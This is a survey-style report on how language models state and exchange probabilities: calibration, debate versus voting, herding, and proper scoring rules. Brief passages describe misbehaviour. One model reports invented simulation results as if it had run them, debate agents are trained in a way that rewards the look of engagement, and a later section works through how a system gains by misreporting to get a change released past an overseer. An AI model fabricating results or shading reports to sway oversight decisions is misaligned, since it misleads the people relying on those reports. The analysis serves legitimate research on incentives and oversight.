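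Overconfidence is common but not universal. On a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez also ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 84%, while Fable 5 had an average confidence of 89% and an accuracy of 97%.

A much larger bias appeared when a model predicted its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then try to resolve them. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the stated probabilities summed to about 54 expected solutions, but the model found 9.

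| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than always saying 0.5. Still, the stated probabilities partly distinguished solved problems from unsolved ones. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time (the AUROC), where chance would give 50%. With only nine successes, this figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Part of the bias may come from choosing problems by their stated probability, which favours the ones the model overrates.

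An overseer can correct this kind of error using past data. Replacing each stated probability with the share of problems solved in its row lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083. Always predicting the overall success rate of 10.3% would score 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the bias. The remaining 0.010 comes from the model's ability to tell which problems it is more likely to solve, and even that figure overstates this ability, because the correction is fitted and tested on the same 87 outcomes.

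Correcting a system's reports doesn't help if the outcome is equally likely whatever the system reports. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, asked models to read the record of an agent's completed task and state the probability that the agent had succeeded. On a benchmark of office workflows, agents succeeded 39% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.50. If a system's reports are unrelated to success, an overseer who corrects them using past data can only replace each one with 0.39, the overall success rate, which the overseer could have used without asking the system.

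A system can look well calibrated even when its probabilities carry no information about which tasks will succeed. King and colleagues also tried to infer an agent's success from the probability that a second model assigned to the wording of the agent's final action. On a software benchmark, these estimates averaged 0.69, close to the actual success rate of 0.73, and their calibration error was only 0.10. But their AUROC was 0.47, which is no better than chance at telling successes from failures. An overseer who checks only calibration would rate this method above a biased but informative one.

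King and colleagues' own method reduces overconfidence without using past outcomes. It splits the claim that the task succeeded into smaller claims, has a model rate each one against the record, and multiplies the ratings. Three claims rated 0.8 each give 0.51. On the office tasks, this cut the calibration error of the open model Qwen 3.8 27B from 0.49 to 0.13, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.62.

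A bias can also vary too much to correct with one formula. Across the specialised decision models that the hallucination study also tested, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%. An overseer should therefore fit a separate correction for each kind of question, and cannot rely on these corrections for a new kind. Retraining may also make a correction obsolete. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, points out that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning.

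### Stated confidence against other signals

A model may contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Some of it may be in the probability the model assigns to each possible answer before printing one. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this internal probability with stated confidence for 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions stated higher confidence than their base versions and had a larger calibration error (0.287 against 0.191).

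This is partly because some models use very few numbers. If a model rates its confidence at 8 or 10 out of 10 for almost every answer, its ratings can't reflect differences between questions. With an open model, an overseer could read the internal probabilities instead, though Zhang and colleagues stress that these are often miscalibrated too. Telling a model that it was doing well or badly changed its stated confidence but didn't bring that confidence closer to its internal probability.

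Another signal is how often a model repeats its answer when sampled several times. Konigsberg allows that disagreement between samples can be a useful sign that a question is difficult or ambiguous. It can also mean that the question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but confidence based on agreement between samples fell from 51% to 36%. Its stated confidence fell only from 95% to 92%. Yes-or-no claims avoid this problem because only one answer can be right.

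A model's decisions can also contain information that its stated probability doesn't. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate chat, they asked for a decision: diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, a statistical test found that the decision helped predict who was ill even when the probability was already known. This would not happen if the stated probability contained all the information the model had.

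Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the prediction by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and some of the smaller figures could be due to chance. For most combinations, the decisions shifted consistently toward diagnosis as the stated probability rose. An ideal reasoner's recommendation adds no information beyond its stated probability, but an overseer of language models may gain a little by asking for both and using past outcomes to check whether the recommendation helps.

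### Coherence and wording

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets tested each of these two rules, and ten tested a third, that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. When they asked related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

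When a model answers several questions in the same chat, it can easily make its later answers match its earlier ones. This removes contradictions between the probabilities it states but doesn't show that the first one was a good estimate.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit per unit staked that someone betting against a model's stated probabilities could guarantee. This profit equals the smallest ε such that changing each probability by at most ε could make the whole set coherent. In one example, the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a share's return and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third, and spreading the correction equally over all three gives an ε of 0.0111.

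Across 15 models, the average ε ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention of morning coffee or a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of the incoherence, but averaging repeated runs removed little of it because the runs were so similar.

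Not every change of wording matters. Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did. It changed Llama 4 Scout's probabilities much more.

An overseer can repair some incoherence without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and, in a separate chat, gives its negation 0.5, the overseer can average 0.6 with 1 − 0.5 to get 0.55. The overseer can also keep the wording of its questions constant and leave out irrelevant details. Any distortion the wording causes is then more likely to be the same in every case, so past data can be used to correct it.

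### Updating on evidence

Recent models usually move their probabilities in the right direction when given new evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on up to 240 short scene descriptions. Each came with a hypothesis, a sentence that people had marked as making it more likely, and one that they had marked as making it less likely. All 15 set-ups moved the right way on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The data doesn't show how large the moves should have been.

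Jhang also varied how the new sentence was introduced. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, "Someone said that" produced moves 2 to 9 points smaller than "Here is something else you learned" did. An ideal reasoner would discount hearsay too, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But in seven set-ups, the hearsay wording made moves in the wrong direction more common, which would be rational only if there were some reason to think the speaker was likely to be wrong.

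A model that starts at 100% can't raise its probability further. Jhang found that asking models for five candidate probabilities with weights, then taking the weighted average, reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every set-up. But in some set-ups it also made the models respond much less to new evidence, by up to 14 points.

Bayes' rule also requires that the same evidence lead to the same probability, whatever order it arrives in. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested language models on this in simulated criminal trials. The models came close to Bayesian updating overall, but their probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect of order.

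Another requirement is the martingale property, that a reasoner should not expect its own probability to rise or fall. Yamin and colleagues tested a version of it by asking language models for the probability of an illness before and after revealing one more fact about the patient. The first probability should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely the model considers each possible fact. The language models usually deviated from this average by more than a simple statistical model trained on the patient data did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments with simple random sequences in which language models also violated the martingale property.

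Larger models' updates seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a coefficient to measure this. According to Jhang, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size across five model families.

Models state much more accurate probabilities when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave models the prior and the exact probability of every result. Without reasoning, the models on average gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner running its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner.

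A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but could not run it, and sometimes reported invented results as if it had. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the right answer. An overseer who wants Bayesian updating should therefore let the model reason and run code.

The protein problems specify the prior and the strength of each piece of evidence. In a code review or a forecast, the model has to estimate both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method in which the model makes only these estimates. For each search result, the model judges how much more likely that result would be if the answer were "yes" than if it were "no". A program then adds up the logarithms of these ratios, multiplies the sum by a discount factor for overlapping evidence, and adds the result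 to the prior log-odds. The discount factor is much like the one for pooling models that have read each other's reasoning. If two equally strong news articles repeat the same press release, a factor of one half counts the release only once.

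## What happens when language models exchange probabilities?

Language models that read each other's answers often come to agree without becoming more accurate. If they have all seen the same question, a vote on their first answers usually works about as well as a debate. An exchange helps more when the models have different information, but the probabilities they state may need correcting before another model can use them.

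### When every model sees the same question

In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from voting on several answers.

In one mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer. This resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

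Suppose three agents each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 2/3 in the right answer. Every agent sees all three answers, including its own. One round has four possible outcomes.

| Right answers given | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2 and 4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3 and 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4 and 2 | 0.67 |
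| 3 | 8/27 | 5 and 1 | 0.83 |

The average of the new belief, weighted by these probabilities, is 2/3, the same as the starting belief. Choi and colleagues prove that the average stays the same for any starting counts and any number of rounds, as long as the agents are identical and all receive each other's responses.

In this example, debating before the vote makes the result slightly less accurate. A majority vote on the first answers is right 20/27 of the time, or 74%, but a vote after one round of debate is right 72% of the time. Each agent is still right 2/3 of the time, but after the debate every agent's belief depends on the same three answers, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together. Two agents give the same answer 59% of the time after the debate, up from 56% before it.

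Ideal reasoners do better than this. Their probability for an event also stays constant on average, but that average includes both the cases where the event happens and the cases where it doesn't. Among the cases where it happens, their probability rises. When the two code inspectors examine a faulty change, the probability of a fault starts at 0.10, averages 0.14 after the first announcement and averages 0.23 after the second. In general, if the prior is p₀ and the announced probability is p, the average of p over the cases where the event happens is

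p₀ + Var(p)/p₀

where Var(p) is the variance of p over all cases. Any announcement that varies with the evidence therefore raises the average belief in what is true.

In the urn model, belief in the right answer doesn't rise, because each answer is a random draw from a belief the agents already share. An agent learns nothing new about the question from a peer's answer, yet it updates as if it had. The model leaves out the reasoning that real agents exchange, which might expose a mistake, so whether debate helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

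Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate format 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, debate and voting differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

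Some earlier results in favour of debate may have come from how researchers extracted the agents' answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% under an older extraction rule. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a standard format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

The agents' average accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. But Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. The start of a debate may lower accuracy even more. Single Qwen agents averaged 81% in arithmetic, while the average in the first recorded debate round was 54%. Neither fall fits a model in which debate is harmless on average.

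Choi and colleagues also tried steering the debates towards the majority, for instance by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still slightly below what voting achieved without debate.

### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve debate by starting it from a more varied set of answers and having each agent state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

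To get more variety, they sampled ten answers and picked five with as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling more randomly did not have this effect. Qwen often gave the same answer in a different language, such as Korean.

Choosing for variety discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten samples give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer can appear at most twice among the five chosen, so the agents have to recognise it by its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues assume that more distinct starting answers never make success less likely, and from this they prove that variety helps. In their experiments, varied starting answers alone beat voting on four of the six benchmarks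 with each model, but did about 2 points worse on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU.

The confidence scores required training. Let w be the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Apart from scaling, the reward for confidence is

z ln w + (1−z) ln(1−w)

An agent that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of −0.61 if it states 0.7 and −0.76 if it states 0.9. Its average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The training also rewarded agents for answering correctly after reading the other agents' answers and confidence, so that they would learn to use both.

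During training, agents began to ignore each other and print only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which rewards the appearance of engagement but may not produce much real engagement. The confidence training made the scores more informative. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama.

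In theory, belief in the right answer tends to rise when agents state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose the three agents in the urn example increase each count by the speaker's confidence instead of by one. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, one round raises the average belief from 0.67 to 0.71. If every answer comes with the same confidence, the average belief stays at 0.67.

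Zhu and colleagues state this as a theorem that applies whenever confidence is positively correlated with being right. But the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the result can fail when the correlation is very weak. The theorem also assumes that agents weight each other exactly according to their confidence scores.

The table compares voting, ordinary debate, and debate with both changes. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

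| Benchmark | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Qwen: both changes | Llama: vote | Llama: debate | Llama: both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
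| ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 |

The changes beat voting in every test, including on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which Zhu and colleagues kept out of the training data. The average gain was 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. To see what confidence contributed, they also trained agents to combine answers without any reward for confidence. With varied starting answers, these agents scored an average of 2.0 points lower than the full method for Qwen and 0.9 points lower for Llama. Confidence seems to help, but the gains are small for a method that needs extra training and several rounds of text.

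### When each model sees half of a maze

Models can gain more from an exchange when they have different information, because each can provide something the other couldn't have worked out alone. Shi and colleagues tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a random half of the squares, and together they had the whole maze. They had to find the only path from the top left corner to the bottom right.

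Before each move, the agents took turns sending messages for four rounds, then made the move the last speaker preferred. A single wrong move ended the attempt. The shortest possible path has ten moves, so even a pair that chooses correctly 90% of the time would finish a ten-move maze only about 35% of the time.

Shi and colleagues first trained small neural networks on two million examples. Networks that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that exchanged only recommended moves did not. In one case, the first network saw half of the maze and gave 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. The second network saw the other half and gave 89% to moving down. The first network then raised its probability for moving down to 99%.

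They then tested four general-purpose models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4), with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes. Stating probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but for the other three models it worked no better than recommending moves, and sometimes worse. As in chained parity, probabilities have an advantage only if the listener can interpret them.

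When each message was corrected with data from past exchanges, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as they had with their uncorrected probabilities. Errors compound along the path, so a modest improvement in each move can double the number of mazes solved. On a ten-move path, doubling requires an increase of about 7% in the chance of choosing each move correctly, for example from 0.84 to 0.90.

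When agents passed on their full responses, including their reasoning, success rates were close to zero for the two models tested this way. This is surprising, because GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Each agent's map takes only 36 characters, so an agent could have sent everything it knew. Shi and colleagues suggest that long or noisy messages are hard to use. An overseer with access to both maps should give both to one model.

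The set-up may understate what language models can do, because the four models were told to hurry, were limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, and are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Even with corrected messages, they performed far worse than the small networks trained on mazes.

### Overconfidence, anchoring and how to correct them

Shi and colleagues describe a distorted report with the formula

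reported pₖ = 1/2 + c(pₖ − 1/2) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − 1/2)

where pₖ is the speaker's correct probability and pₖ₋₁ is the number it has just received. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a value below 1 means underconfidence. A positive λ means anchoring, in which the previous speaker's number pulls the report towards itself even after the speaker has properly taken that number into account.

Anchoring can make a listener misread the evidence. In the three-clue example of chained parity, the first system announces 0.70, and the second should reply 0.55 or 0.85, depending on its own clue. If the correct reply is 0.55, c is 1 and λ is 0.8, the second system reports 0.71 instead. A listener that expects either 0.55 or 0.85 will choose 0.85, because it is closer, and infer the opposite of what the second system saw. With no anchoring, c would have to exceed 4 to cause the same mistake.

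To correct a report for anchoring, an overseer must also use the previous message, as conversation calibration requires. If c is 1 and λ is 0.5, a report of 0.65 is corrected to 0.55 when it follows 0.70, but to 0.75 when it follows 0.30.

The method corrects one round at a time:

1. Run the first speaker on many past cases and record its stated probabilities.
2. Use the outcomes to fit a function that turns those probabilities into accurate ones.
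3. Send the corrected probabilities to the next speaker and record its replies.
4. Fit a second function that takes both the reply and the corrected message before it.
5. Continue in the same way for each later round.

The order matters because correcting one message changes the replies to it. For the GPT models, Shi and colleagues used small neural networks as the correcting functions and fitted them to 100 mazes. Their only input was the stated probabilities, not the maze, so the networks couldn't add information missing from the messages.

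In a controlled test, Shi and colleagues distorted the messages of their trained maze networks. When they distorted only the scale of the stated confidence, without anchoring, the success rate collapsed, and correcting each report on its own recovered much of the loss. When they added anchoring, a correction that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of the loss. They did not estimate c or λ for the GPT models, so the formula may not describe what was wrong with those models' reports.

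Some of the gain comes from the position of the exit. Because it is at the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, and a correcting function can learn this without learning anything about how a model expresses uncertainty. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude rule that replaced any message favouring up or left with a 50% chance each for down and right.

For GPT-5.4-nano, the crude rule did about as well as the full correction, so the model's improvement is weak evidence that the two agents had become better at pooling what they saw. A pair that never moves up or left can still finish roughly two thirds of such mazes. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds, which suggests that the detailed probabilities contained some useful information. An overseer should check how much of an improvement comes from knowing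 which outcomes are common before attributing it to the exchange.

Another option was to run each model ten times and send the share of runs that chose each move. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked about as well as the correction. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than asking for probabilities, because the model often repeated the same wrong move and so appeared too certain. The correction needs only one run per message, but it requires past cases with known outcomes.

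### How strongly do models react to each other?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, directly measured how models respond to another model's stated reliability. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them the answer of a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy that varied from 50% to 100%. They calibrated the answering model's internal probabilities and used them to measure its confidence.

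Suppose a model choosing between two answers is 80% confident in one and is told that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose the other. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 63%. For Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice moved confidence an average of 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would lower the model's confidence to about 37% and make it switch answers. Supporting advice moved confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

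When advice with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed with Gemma, the model switched its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. Such advice is no better than a coin toss and should have had no effect. The prompt also said that the adviser had learned from the same data as Gemma. If that made their errors overlap, Gemma should have responded even less to an informative adviser, and the measured ratio understates its overreaction.

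Models can also stick to their earlier answers when they can see them. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when that answer stayed visible. Seeing its earlier answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information. GPT-4o also tended to keep visible answers, and it gave too much weight to opposing advice. An overseer who uses past exchanges to correct models' reported probabilities should therefore keep the conversation format fixed, because showing or hiding a model's previous answer changes how its next probability should be interpreted.

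Open debate makes it harder to separate the effect of a confidence score from that of a good argument. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. Each model was more likely to concede to a more confident opponent, but confident opponents may also have had better arguments. In 577 cases, debate corrected a first speaker that had been wrong with more than 90% confidence.

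The models' confidence scores were a less useful guide to what had happened in the debate. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became much more confident in that answer than it had been in its original one, while a model that kept its answer did not become less confident after criticism. An overseer who added up the final scores would probably count some evidence twice, as happened when Elahi and colleagues combined models' confidence after a debate.

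Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, found that models changed their answers most often when they had low confidence in their own answer and high "perceived confidence" in a peer. Perceived confidence was the model's own probability for the peer's answer, since the peer stated no probability. Models switched 48% of the time when a peer gave their second-ranked answer and 29% of the time when it gave their last-ranked answer. An ideal reasoner would also switch more readily to an answer it already found plausible, so this pattern alone doesn't show excessive conformity.

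Peers who all agree can influence a model much more than peers who are divided. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, without any reasoning. When all six gave the same wrong answer, models that had been right changed to a wrong answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six were right, models that had been wrong corrected themselves 51.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% with divided peers.

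Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. This left less room for unanimous correct peers to help. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder than those it first got right.

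The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen 2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost completely, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. After such an exchange, Qwen's final answer gives the overseer almost no information beyond the peers' answers. The overseer should therefore record each model's report before that model sees the others' reports.

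Labels can also increase conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when peers had no labels and 23.5% when peers had a safety credential. A credential could be a good reason to trust a peer, but only if its holders are right more often.

A model may also change its answer without changing its stated confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that can interpret images and found that three identical assertions from peers could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence hardly changed. An overseer who saw only the final answer and its confidence score would not know that peers had changed the model's answer.

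In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that most methods that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less willing to accept right ones. Letting the models reason made them better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones on MMLU questions whose answers they could derive, but the trade-off remained on GPQA's harder science questions and SimpleQA's factual questions. A model that can't check a peer's answer has to judge how reliable the peer is, which requires knowing the peer's track record.

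## What changes when systems gain by misreporting?

An overseer can make honest reporting the best strategy for a system that reports once and aims only to score well against the real outcome. The score might determine a payment to the company that runs the system, or serve as reward in the system's training. If the system will report again later, it may gain by misleading the other systems first. If its goals depend on the overseer's decision, it may gain by misreporting to influence that decision. If nobody ever learns the outcome, the overseer can't score the report this way.

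### Why honesty pays for a single report

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting its true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a system believes that a change is faulty with probability p and reports r. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. The first code inspector believes the probability is 0.3, so its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.3, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 0.

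Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the report r and the outcome, the inspector's expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r. The inspector would minimize this by reporting 0, even though it believes the probability is 0.3.

A proper rule can also fail if the system gains from what the overseer does with the report. Suppose the overseer blocks a change when the report is above 0.5, and the system gains 0.04 points whenever a change is released. If the system believes 0.6, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24 and gets the change blocked. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25 but gets the change released, so the system gains 0.04 for an extra penalty of 0.01. It will report 0.5 for any belief between 0.5 and 0.7. Multiplying the penalties by 100 while keeping the gain at 0.04 would shrink that range to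 between 0.5 and 0.52, where blocking and releasing are almost equally good.

### Paying for improvements

When several systems report in turn, the overseer can pay each of them for improving on the current probability. This is the idea of the market scoring rule, invented by the economist Robin Hanson and analysed by Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. Anyone who changes the probability pays the score of the old number and receives the score of the new one. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from r to r′ receives

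ln(r′/r) if the event happens, and ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if it does not.

The two code inspectors would receive the following payments for moving the probability from the prior of 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.72.

| Move | Payment if the change is faulty | Payment if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector, 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Second inspector, 0.30 to 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.92 |
| Total | 1.97 | −1.17 |

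The total depends only on the first and last probabilities, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the first probability is 0.1, the overseer can therefore never pay out more than ln 10, about 2.30, however many systems take part.

On a trader's last turn, the old probability is fixed and the trader has no later earnings to influence. The payment then works like an ordinary proper score, so the trader expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. On earlier turns, a trader might give up some profit to mislead the others and then earn more by correcting them. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues call this bluffing.

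### When to reveal evidence

Whether a trader gains by holding evidence back depends on whether the traders' evidence consists of substitutes or complements. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the expected payment for revealing a piece of evidence equals the uncertainty it removes, given what is already public. The first inspector's expected payment is 0.0230 bits if it reports first and 0.0203 if it reports second, and the second inspector's is 0.0475 if it reports first and 0.0448 if it reports second. Both earn more by reporting first, as expected with substitutes.

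Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that when the evidence is independent given the answer, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly and immediately. In an equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof starts with a market in which Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again. The expected total payment for all their evidence is fixed, so Alice earns whatever Bob doesn't. Bob earns less when his evidence is easier to predict from Alice's first move, and no move makes it easier to predict than one that reveals everything she knows.

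With complements, Alice earns more by waiting. Suppose she and Bob each see one of the earlier coins that land heads 60% of the time, and the market starts at 0.48, the prior probability that the coins differ. If Alice honestly announces 0.4 or 0.6, she earns 0.028 bits on average. Bob then knows both coins, moves the price to 0 or 1, and earns 0.971. If Alice leaves the price at 0.48, Bob reveals his coin on his only turn, and she then collects the 0.971 bits.

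If Bob trusts her, Alice can earn even more by lying. Suppose she holds heads but announces 0.6, as if she held tails. Bob draws the wrong conclusion whichever coin he has, and moves the price to, say, 0.99 when it should be near 0. Alice loses about 0.1 bits on average with her first move, but gains 6.6 bits by moving the price from 0.99 to 0.01.

Bob would not trust such announcements for long, so in equilibrium a bluffer has to mix truth with deception. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies the same three-move market and shows that the best strategy Alice could publicly commit to is also, up to a negligible error, part of an equilibrium when she can't commit. Her advantage therefore doesn't depend on Bob being naive.

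If the market has no last turn, both traders may keep waiting. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that with independent evidence, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades. They suggest shrinking later payments, which makes the price approach the full-information probability exponentially fast but need not make traders honest at once. In the coin example, if payments were multiplied by a fraction d after each turn, Alice would earn 0.971d² bits by waiting for the third turn, so reporting honestly on the first turn would earn her more only if d were below about 0.17.

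An overseer could also give every system the score of the final probability. No system would then gain from another's mistake. But a system that did no work would get the same score as the others, so this works better for systems that already have their evidence than for systems that must search for it.

### Separable securities

Bluffing delays the pooling of evidence but doesn't always prevent it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) builds on a 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky about when the prices of securities must eventually reach the truth. Securities here are contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise.

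A security is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader's expected value for it would be the same number v in every state the prior allows, even though its true value differs from v in at least one of those states. The price could then get stuck at v. If no such prior exists, the security is separable.

A security that pays if two coins differ is non-separable, because with fair coins both traders always say 0.5. This holds even if the coins are biased, since the definition covers every possible prior. A security that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails values it at 0, so the traders could settle on a higher price only if tails were impossible, and then both would know that it pays.

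Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable and the traders' combined evidence determines its value, the price converges to that value in every equilibrium. This holds for any starting price, and even if traders bluff. At any wrong price, at least one trader has evidence that would let it profit by moving the price. But he assumed that traders reason perfectly and have unlimited turns.

### Three AI traders and four puzzles

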